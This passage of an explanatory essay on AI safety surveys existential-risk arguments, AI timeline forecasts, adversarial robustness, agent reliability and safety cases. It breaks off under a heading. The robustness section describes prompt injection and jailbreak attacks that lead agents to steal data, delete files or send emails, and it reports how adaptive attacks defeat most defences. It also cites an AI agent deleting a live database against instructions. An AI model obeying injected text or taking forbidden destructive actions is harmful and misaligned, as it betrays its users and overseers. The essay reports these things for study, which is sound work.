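The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that gradual harms of this sort could lead to an existential catastrophe. In "decisive" risk, a sudden event such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence causes human extinction or irreversible collapse. In "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and worsen one another, weakening society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

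For instance, convincing fakes might lead people to stop believing the news and official warnings. Companies might replace the staff who know how to run power stations by hand, while AI makes attacks on those stations cheaper. None of this would be catastrophic by itself. But if attackers then cut off electricity across a continent, people might ignore official instructions and engineers might be unable to restart the grid. The disaster would have built up through years of ordinary failures, with no single AI system to blame.

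On this account, the two kinds of risk can lead to the same outcome in different ways. A researcher can therefore worry about existential risk without expecting superintelligence, and some present harms matter for humanity's long-term survival.

Accumulative risk involves familiar technology, but the claim that it could be existential is still speculative. Many societies have recovered from wars and epidemics that wrecked their institutions. For harms to accumulate into a permanent collapse, they would have to reinforce one another faster than people could repair them, everywhere that mattered. There is no agreed way to measure how close a society is to that point.

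### An argument that did not depend on dates

Treating "long-term" as a date can also make people answer the wrong argument. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Oren Etzioni, co-author of the 1994 call for safe software agents, replied in 2016 with a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon. He suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not assume superintelligence was imminent.

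Prunkl and Whittlestone used this exchange to show how the two camps misread each other. Bostrom's argument depends on how bad the outcome could be and on the possibility that people could reduce the risk by starting early. A survey about arrival dates does not refute either point. If a dam might fail in 30 years and a replacement takes 25 years to build, the town below it should not wait to start building. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could make useful progress on it in 2016.

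Dates matter somewhat to that second disagreement. If superintelligence were a century away, researchers would know much more about its design later, and early work might be wasted. The survey was therefore relevant to when people should do the work, but it could not show that the risk was unreal.

### When the long term may be a few years away

Baum (2016) described a dispute in which even people who wanted early action accepted that superintelligent machines might be decades or centuries away. In November 2026, several forecasters gave much shorter estimates.

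The shortest timeline came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

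Their main evidence was a report from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though its researchers would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is close to 2 to the power of 0.8. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

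They then used several methods to project when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave a date by the end of 2027. An exponential extension of researchers' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their more detailed model that matched the 1.7-fold estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a slower pace in May 2026.

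The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on data from the same company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published METR report, calling it proprietary. OpenAI released richer data and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, data on real work at OpenAI show that the length of task AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the shortest forecasts implied.

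The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts more than once. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI automating AI research in 2027. Romania's Antena 3 reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that a later update moved superintelligence to 2034. The group then shortened its forecasts in April 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved one median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. That estimate was for when AI would be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, but if "long-term" means "after a certain date", a problem could switch categories several times while a researcher was completing a doctorate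 on it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly shortened his forecast within a few months. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from failing school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Critics point out that these systems are much better at proving results than at inventing new theories. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a change improves a model and can run an experiment to find out.

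Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

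Their main disagreement is about a possible feedback loop in which better AI finds ways to get more out of the same chips and roughly the same data, producing still better AI. Kokotajlo expects this loop to speed up progress dramatically once AI can do all the research. Erdil doubts that improvements in software alone would keep it going for long. In February Bengio and colleagues had judged it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate sharply.

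Even Erdil's median estimate of 2040 is early by the standards of the older debate. It falls within 25 years of Etzioni's article, so full automation would probably meet Etzioni's test for what deserves attention. It also falls within the middle ground of 5 to 15 years ahead, which the University of Cambridge article recommended studying because it is near enough to foresee and far enough off to influence. On Kokotajlo's view, the decisive change could come before that period begins.

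### Disagreements that short forecasts leave in place

If advanced AI is a few years away, when a problem begins no longer separates near-term from long-term problems very well. In remarks quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, said the danger had gone from a hypothetical one at some future time to a severe one within 6 to 12 months. Those who accept this can worry about superintelligence without valuing future generations, since it would threaten people alive now. How long a harm lasts still matters, because extinction is permanent, while a company can correct a biased hiring model next year.

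Researchers now differ more sharply in how certain they are. Those who want to act on the short-timeline forecasts rely on extrapolation and on a report whose crucial data outsiders cannot see. Others give more weight to what AI does in ordinary work, where its mistakes are easier to count.

Near-term and long-term problems are also separated by how extreme the possible outcomes are, because people disagree about how much the size of a possible disaster should make up for weak evidence that it will happen. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower one called for a serious plan. But Kokotajlo wants a substantial slowdown, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

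Capability also still matters to the distinction, largely regardless of dates. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about whether the mostly decent behaviour of current AI is good evidence of the way far more capable systems would treat people. If it is, researchers can learn a good deal about those systems by testing today's agents. But if behaviour changes as AI gains the ability to outwit its overseers, those tests could be misleading even when the more capable system is only a year away.

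## How robust are deployed systems, and why is robustness hard to achieve?

Robustness is a near-term problem because systems in use already fail, and researchers can count the failures. Newer systems handle many accidents better than older ones did, but systems do much worse against determined attackers. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests.

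### Accidents and attacks

Accidental failures can come from distribution shift, from noise such as raindrops on a lens, or from rare cases that the training data hardly covers. A company can measure how often they happen and plan for them. Suppose a model that sorts parcels misreads one address in 10,000. A depot that handles 50,000 parcels a day can expect about five to be missorted, and a clerk can correct them. Training the model on more varied address labels will usually reduce the number of errors.

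If a model that usually reads parcel addresses correctly misreads every address printed next to a certain pattern of specks, a thief who discovers the pattern can print it on any parcel they want to steal. Researchers therefore distinguish average-case performance, on typical inputs, from worst-case performance, on the inputs the system handles worst.

Developers cannot find every failure by checking every possible input. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for vision models, consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible photographs has more than 362,000 digits. An attacker needs only one photograph on which the model fails, among all those that might matter to the developer. The attacker also usually acts after the system has been released and can study it first.

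### Training against the worst case

The best-tested defence for image models is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the right answers for the altered images. They look for the weights *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training image and *y* is its correct label, such as "cat". An attacker adds a change *δ* to the image, chosen from a set Δ of allowed changes. The model's answer to the altered image is *f*, and the loss *L* measures how wrong that answer is. For the inner maximum, developers search Δ for the change that causes the largest loss. E is the average over the training examples. The outer minimum means adjusting the weights to make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

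Developers cannot find the exact maximum, so they approach it in small steps, each of which takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With ten attack steps for every training step, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers learned to do adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs changed to fool it. Early versions used weak or ready-made changes, and the models quickly failed against stronger attacks. Models became meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new worst-case changes throughout training, as Madry and colleagues did in 2018, and even then they were robust only to the kinds of change the developers had searched for.

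RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the method's progress. One of its main tests uses tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, birds and aeroplanes, and lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people hardly notice. An ordinarily trained model classifies 94.78 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly, and none of them under attack. The 2018 model from Madry and colleagues classified 87.14 per cent correctly when unaltered and 44.04 per cent under attack. The best score under attack rose to about 66 per cent by the end of 2020 and 71 per cent in 2023. In April 2026 the highest score was still 73.71 per cent, from a model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

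That model also gets 93.68 per cent of unaltered photographs right, so the loss in accuracy has shrunk from nearly eight percentage points to about one. But its developers used a much larger network and added 300 million synthetic images to the original training set of 50,000. An attacker can still fool it on about a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise get right. On a harder test with 100 classes, a leading model listed by RobustBench falls from 75.22 per cent accuracy to 42.66 per cent under attack.

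A defence at the bottom of the ten-class list, presented at a leading conference in 2020, kept 93.79 per cent accuracy on unaltered photographs but scored 0.26 per cent under attack. Its designers had evidently not tested it against strong enough attacks. The leaderboard's standard test, AutoAttack, is meant to prevent this by combining several attacks, some of which use the model's internal workings. *RobustBench* explains that designers might tailor defences to AutoAttack, so the organisers also invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to each defence, and these have lowered some scores. One model scored 75.28 per cent on the standard test, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack reduced that to 73.10. Another fell from 71.28 to 64.20.

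All these scores depend on the choice of Δ. A model trained to withstand small changes in brightness has not been trained to handle a sticker, a tilted sign or a camera from another manufacturer.

### A guarantee and its limits

A defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness avoids this by proving that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. One well-known method is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019. RobustBench's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, cites their paper as an example of a provable guarantee.

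The method works by voting. To classify a picture of a stop sign, the system makes many copies, adds different random noise to each one, and asks the model to label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If a proportion *p* of the copies, more than half, receive the label "stop sign", then no change to the original picture smaller than

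*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a proportion *p* of a normal distribution below it. The size of a change is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original picture. An attacker who changes the picture by a distance *d* shifts the whole cloud by *d*. In the worst case for the defender, all the points labelled "stop sign" lie on the side the cloud is moving away from. The share of votes for "stop sign" then falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. The share stays above one half as long as *d* is less than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

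Suppose the values in the picture run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.5, and 90 per cent of the copies receive the label "stop sign". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64. If an attacker spreads a change of that length evenly over all 150,528 values, each value changes by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017. That is about 0.42 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255, which is far too small to see.

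The attacker could instead concentrate the change in one place. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, shifts each value by about nine levels. A black sticker on a white part of the sign changes each value there by up to 255 levels, which is far outside the guarantee.

Larger limits require more noise or more copies. Noise with *σ* = 0.5 is already about 128 brightness levels per value, so the model has to recognise a stop sign through heavy static, and more noise would make that harder. The system must also estimate *p* from a finite number of copies. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, it can guarantee a radius of about 1.9 with 99.9 per cent confidence, or 1.25 levels per value when spread evenly. Few driverless cars could run a model 100,000 times for each camera image.

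The guarantee holds against every attack that stays within the limit. It has the same structure as the verification theorems that Russell and colleagues described in 2015, with the assumption that the change is smaller than *R* and the requirement that the answer stays the same. If the model mistook the stop sign for a speed limit sign to begin with, the certificate guarantees that changes within the limit won't correct the mistake.

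### Go programs with a blind spot

The board game Go is a good test of whether these weaknesses disappear once a system is good enough at its task. Go programs play far better than any human, and an opponent has only a limited number of options at each move. Because the game is a contest, a program also trains against an opponent from the start.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent through repeated games against KataGo, using only the opponent's side of each game as training data. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first opponent won by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that blocked this trick and trained a new opponent.

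The second opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to protect and then lost. The strategy is poor Go, and amateurs beat it easily. Human experts also learned it and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

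*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues let the attacker practise against the improved program, the attacker's win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent. This practice used 8 per cent as much computing as the defence. They also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then loses much more.

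The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program almost always beat the attackers it had practised against, as long as it could look ahead a little. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the program, still won 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent when the program examined 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds, trained with more computing than the new one, won 42 per cent even at 65,536 positions.

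The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games, so the type of network was not the cause.

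The variants of the ring attack look much alike to people, and novices can easily be taught to defend against them. The programs seem to have learned to resist each variant without learning what the variants had in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against copies of itself may never meet positions that expose a weakness. If they are right, systems trained in other ways might not share this weakness.

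The defences made attacks require more resources, which is useful if attackers' resources are limited. But KataGo was still less robust than a careful amateur, even though the attack is simple enough to describe in a sentence.

### Hidden instructions

Language models are harder to defend than Go programs. A language model receives its user's request and the web page it is reading as one stream of text, and no technical barrier stops it from treating the page as instructions. This makes prompt injection possible. Attackers can use it to steal private data, delete files or send emails in the user's name. In a related attack, the jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules.

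Adversarial training is also harder to apply to text. For photographs, developers can define Δ as a small change in brightness. An attacker who writes a web page can use any words, so developers have no small set of changes to search, and a slight rewording can change a model's response unpredictably.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the designers had reported that almost no attacks got through. They had typically replayed a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries something, observes the result and revises the attempt to suit the defence. They automated some of these attacks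 and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

| Type of defence | How it works | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Developers add instructions that emphasise the user's task or forbid harmful answers | At least 95 per cent of attacks succeeded against all three defences tested |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of known attacks | At least 96 per cent succeeded against all three |
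| Filtering | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | More than 90 per cent succeeded against three filters and 71 per cent against a fourth |
| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test that outside text should not affect | One defence failed in every case; attacks on the other succeeded 76 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked |

Some defences did much worse on the new tests than on the old ones. One trained defence had let through 2 per cent of a standard set of attacks, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the same tasks. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. On a selected group of tasks, the best automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them, so a defence that resists automated attacks may still fail against people.

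These figures do not show how often real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and some of their attacks used feedback, such as a filter's confidence score, that an outsider might not get. They also tested different defences in different ways, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences fairly. They acknowledge that filters remain useful for stopping careless or opportunistic attackers. But the study shows that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security.

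Even a low success rate can be dangerous when an attack is easy to repeat. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can put the same hidden instruction on thousands of web pages and wait for agents to read them.

Giving an agent only the access its task requires, known as least privilege, limits the damage from an attack even when nobody recognises it. An agent that summarises emails but has no permission to send them cannot forward a confidential message, whatever instructions it reads. But people want agents to send emails and book flights, and each new permission gives an attacker something else to exploit. The updated *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes reliability and security concerns as leading obstacles to the use of agents.

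### Reliability when nobody is attacking

Agents also fail without an attacker. In one case, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite this and similar incidents as evidence that an agent's average success rate leaves out much of what its users need to know. They borrowed four further questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

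- **Consistency:** Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions?
- **Robustness:** Does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently?
- **Predictability:** Does its stated confidence match how often it is right, and can it tell its successes from its failures?
- **Safety:** Does it break rules, and how much harm follows when it does?

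The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles a simulated airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail about a fifth of the time, and changed details such as date formats.

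Their measure of consistency for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the proportion of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of five attempts scores 1, as does one that fails all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The measure is strict because a customer entitled to a refund should get it on the first request.

AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* announced the first version of the study in February 2026 and reported modest gains in reliability over nearly two years, based on 14 models. The final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 and reaches much the same conclusion. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

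Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes two corrections the team made. The original formula gave a consistency score of zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted the same as two. Agents could also sometimes find GAIA's answers, either in a file on the test computer or on websites that hosted copies. After the team fixed both problems and added newer models, the general pattern remained. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

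Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well, but rewording their instructions without changing the meaning could still cause errors. Newer models were better at matching their confidence to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which particular answers were wrong, which a person needs to know when deciding what to check. The newest models also broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The same agent's scores could vary widely between the two sets of tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other.

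How small the gains in reliability look depends partly on how they are measured. Of the 15 agents, the least accurate completed 16.7 per cent of tasks and scored 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most accurate completed 80.0 per cent and scored 0.85. The difference in reliability looks small beside the difference in accuracy, but it is substantial when measured by distance from a perfect reliability score, which was about half as large for the most accurate agent as for the least accurate.

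The consistency measure can also hide progress. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time drops from 1 to 0 on this measure, although most users would prefer the improved agent. The least accurate agent in the study scored higher on outcome consistency than ten of the other 14, largely because it failed so consistently. Rabanser and colleagues are right that accuracy and reliability need separate measurements, but the two are best read together.

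The study also covers only two sets of tasks, runs the agents in only one way on each, and relies on a language model to judge whether they broke rules. Companies have since released more capable models than those tested. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in models' answers where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those in the study.

### Small errors over many steps

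Unreliability matters more in long tasks. An agent that has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task, if the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Cutting the error rate per step tenfold lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

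Real agents do not fit these assumptions exactly, because an agent that runs its own tests may notice a mistake and correct it. If it corrects nine mistakes out of ten, its effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. Better recovery can therefore help as much as better accuracy. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

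The other assumption, that errors are independent, can make the estimated completion rate too low or too high. Suppose an agent gets every step wrong in 1 per cent of its jobs and every step right in the rest. Its average success rate per step is still 99 per cent, but it now completes 99 per cent of its jobs. If the bad jobs have something in common, such as a file format that the agent can't read, its owner can send them to a person. But one error can also make later errors more likely. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, long conversations led it to invent facts and turn hostile, so the company limited their length. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as errors compounding, with small instabilities growing into large departures from what the designers intended.

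The same success rate can therefore be good enough for one use and unacceptable for another. A coding assistant that gets 90 per cent of its suggestions right may be useful to a programmer who checks each one before using it. The same rate may be unacceptable for an agent that pays refunds, because nobody checks them before the money is sent.

### Does greater capability bring robustness?

Two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, one on a known set of tasks and the other unpredictably, so greater capability does not guarantee robustness. Some people nevertheless expect robustness to follow from capability, without separate work by developers. A system that always did the right thing, whatever the input, would indeed be consistent and robust. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy but reply that current systems are far from it, and that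 developers keep inventing harder tasks as systems improve.

For accidental failures, the evidence partly supports the optimists. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at withstanding faults and rewording, matching confidence to accuracy, and following rules. Models that reason at length before answering were also more reliable than those that don't. But smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and don't use the same one each time.

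The case that more capable systems are more robust is much weaker for deliberate attacks. The Go program KataGo was already better than any human when it lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Searching more positions per move helped KataGo, but only slowly. Wang and colleagues' attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, more than 2,000 times as many as it needed to outplay the best humans. Language models could prove more robust because they learn from far more varied material than KataGo, which learned by playing Go against itself, but their attackers also have far more freedom than a Go player.

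People give more capable agents longer tasks and more permissions, so failures may become more common or more serious even as the error rate per step falls.

More capable AI could do more for robustness if developers used it to look for weaknesses. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as teaching KataGo to resist them. The researchers think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. More capable AI might find such attacks with much less computing. Attackers could use it too, but a developer can run the search before anyone else has access to the system.

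## How can anyone show that a deployed system is safe?

A developer who has searched for weaknesses and fixed them still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release, and then convince a regulator or the public. Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants have long faced the same problem. Their method helps organise the argument that an AI system is safe, but the numbers that argument needs are much harder to get for AI.

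### From hazards to a safety case

Engineers start by listing hazards, the situations in which a system could hurt someone. For a driverless car, one hazard is entering a freeway lane where people are working. Engineers find hazards by studying past accidents and asking what would happen if each function ran too late, too early or not at all.

They then rate how severe and how likely each hazard is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car enters a closed lane once in every million freeway miles and hits a worker in one of every 500 such entries. It would then hit a worker once in every 500 million miles. Because such a collision could kill someone, it usually justifies more work, even though a scraped bumper at the same rate would hardly matter.

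The next step is to reduce the risk. The surest way is to remove the hazard, for example by keeping the car off freeways. If the company wants to offer freeway trips, it can make the car less likely to enter a closed section by improving how it recognises closures, or make entry less harmful by having the car slow down whenever it is unsure. Engineers put less trust in measures that depend on staff staying alert. They also repeat the analysis after each change, because a fix can create a new hazard. For example, a car that brakes hard for every stray cone may get hit from behind.

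Because some risk always remains, the developer uses a safety case to argue that this risk is acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "the car does not put road workers at unreasonable risk", and divides it into narrower claims that evidence can support. One might be that the car recognises closures marked with cones, barrels or parked trucks, supported by test results for each. If the developer has tested only upright cones, a reviewer can see what is missing. Unlike a mathematical proof, which takes its assumptions for granted, a safety case should also give evidence that its assumptions hold on real roads.

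Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. Waymo also uses a safety case, which it describes as a formal explanation of how it decides that a car is ready to drive without a human. The stated goal is "absence of unreasonable risk".

The main weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who looks for reasons to reject it and is free to do so.

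### Where learned systems strain the method

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and argued that AI safety research is a natural extension of older safety engineering. For example, they compared work on noisy data to reliability engineering, and work on adversarial attacks to computer security. The fields share many aims, but safety engineers have usually relied on facts about their machines that developers of learned systems lack.

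Engineers can list the ways a brake valve might fail because they have a full specification of what it should do. Nobody can write down every arrangement of cones, trucks and hand signals that means "this lane is closed", so developers train a model to recognise closures. Without a full specification, they cannot list all the ways the model might be wrong.

Engineers also estimate how often a system will fail by multiplying the failure rates of its redundant parts. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both should miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But if the sensors rely on models trained on similar data, they may miss many of the same obstacles. If the second misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first misses, both fail on one obstacle in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as the multiplication suggests.

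Updates are another problem, because retraining a model to recognise barrels better may change how it responds to bicycles, whereas a new valve of the same design should behave like the old one. A car or a web-browsing agent also encounters whatever other people put in front of it, while a factory robot can work inside a fence.

Hazard analysis is still worth doing despite these problems. A team that lists "enters a construction zone" as a hazard but estimates its probability badly is better off than a team that never lists it. But these problems make developers depend more on counting what happens once the system is in use.

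### The miles needed to show that a car rarely kills

In *Driving to Safety*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people less often than human drivers do. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let *r* be the death rate per mile that the cars need to beat. If their true rate were exactly *r*, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is lower, a developer needs a run of miles so long that cars with rate *r* would have had at most a 1 − *C* chance of completing it without a death. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

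*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*

For 95 per cent confidence, dividing −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over that distance, and would have a 5 per cent chance of causing none.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles without a death that would show their death rate is below the human rate. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles, and a safer car would need more because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so showing that the cars' injury rate is below the human rate would take only about 3.9 million miles without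 a reported injury.

They concluded that companies could not show a low death rate by test-driving their cars before release. Waymo has since driven almost the required distance, but mostly by running a taxi service, so other road users were exposed to whatever risk there was while Waymo gathered the evidence.

### When deaths have occurred

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. That is just short of the 275 million that would be enough if nobody had died, but at least two fatal crashes involved its cars in that period. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, the first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes the second, which happened in Tempe,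 Arizona, that September. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle.

Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either crash. A fair comparison still has to count both, because the human figure of 1.09 includes every death, whoever was to blame.

Kalra and Paddock also give a version of the formula that allows for failures. For very rare events it is practically the same as

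*C* = 1 − Σ (*rn*)ⁱe^(−*rn*)/*i*!

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*, the number of deaths observed. It subtracts the probability that cars no safer than human drivers would have had *k* deaths or fewer. Each death adds well over 100 million miles to the distance required.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
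| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Given two deaths, Waymo has driven less than half the distance it needs to show that its death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Its observed rate is about 0.74, but the true rate could be as high as 2.3 at the same level of confidence. The confidence that the true rate is below the human rate is only about 57 per cent.

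Even this comparison is rough, because the human figure covers every kind of American road and vehicle. It also counts deaths differently. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's fleet is like one of those cars, so a fair human benchmark would be higher than 1.09. But slow city streets may be less deadly than the national average, which would lower the benchmark. Correcting for these differences would change the 57 per cent, but a handful of deaths is too few for a firm conclusion either way. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to report on deaths separately.

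A third death occurred in Dallas, after the period covered by the mileage count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that, according to preliminary police findings, an SUV struck a man in the road and knocked him into the path of a Waymo. The company said its car had slowed to about 5 miles an hour.

### What the injury record shows

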